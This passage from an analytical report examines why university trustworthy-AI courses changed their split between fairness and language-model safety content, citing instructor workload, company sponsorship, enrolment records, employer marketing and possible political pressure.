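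Many instructors also lack the time to prepare new material. The educators in *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) complained that they lacked time to update their teaching materials, and many relied on blog posts or on colleagues at other universities. Their universities often did not pay for time spent on professional development. This may be why some courses, such as *IST 597*, change so little.

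Companies can make a new subject easier to teach. The AI company Thinking Machines gave Wang's students at San Diego access to Tinker, its tool for fine-tuning models, for their homework and projects. Wang thanks the company on the course page and says that sponsorship does not affect the content. Access to Tinker doesn't seem to have led the course to spend more lectures on fine-tuning, since training models to be safe still had only one.

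Alignment has some theorems too. Under Rice's theorem, no program can correctly judge, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Dougherty points out that this rules out any fully general test of whether AI systems behave as intended. It does not rule out proofs about particular systems. Dougherty suggests a 15-minute discussion after the proof. This would give students some material on alignment without adding a lecture, but published schedules would probably not show it.

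### Students, employers and politics

Student demand for language models may explain Stanford's change, but direct evidence is scarce. UW Courses, a website with grade records for the University of Wisconsin, lists 36 letter grades for the trustworthy AI course in autumn 2020, 21 in spring 2024 and 60 in spring 2026. Enrolment seems to have nearly tripled in the last two years of that period. But the site's summary still describes a course on differential privacy, fairness and adversarial machine learning, so students may want the subject as a whole rather than language models in particular. A larger room could also explain part of the increase.

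Some instructors let students influence the content directly, but a seminar like Ullman's is weak evidence of what students want, because the instructor proposed the themes.

Employers plausibly influence the division too. UCLA Extension, which teaches working adults, advertises its trustworthy machine learning course with generative AI, compliance, "industry-standard tools" and fairness. In *Data-Driven Security/Privacy/Fairness*, an autumn 2022 course, the instructor promised students the background to apply for jobs in algorithmic fairness, data privacy and adversarial machine learning. Both course pages present fairness as useful for finding work. Neither the Stanford nor the ETH course page mentions employers as a reason for dropping fairness.

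The effect of political pressure in the United States since 2025 is harder to assess. Fairness lectures deal with discrimination by race and sex, and an instructor who cut one for political reasons might not announce it. According to *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), university support for AI ethics education is inconsistent and often depends on political circumstances, as recent events in the United States demonstrate. That single sentence is about ethics education in general and doesn't identify a course that lost lectures.

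The subject is also political in a more ordinary sense. *Fairness*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on building machine-learning products, says discussions of fairness are often necessarily political because the people involved want different things. Some instructors may avoid the subject for that reason, but they would have had the same reason in 2020, when Stanford's CS 335 spent seven lectures on it.

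The dates are also evidence against politics as a general explanation. Stanford dropped its fairness lectures in 2023, and the average share across combined courses had already fallen by the 2023–24 academic year. ETH and CISPA cut fairness in 2025 and 2026, but they are in Switzerland and Germany. Penn's change, between 2024 and 2026, is the only American one whose timing fits a political explanation, and Penn still teaches nine or ten fairness lectures in Kearns's course.
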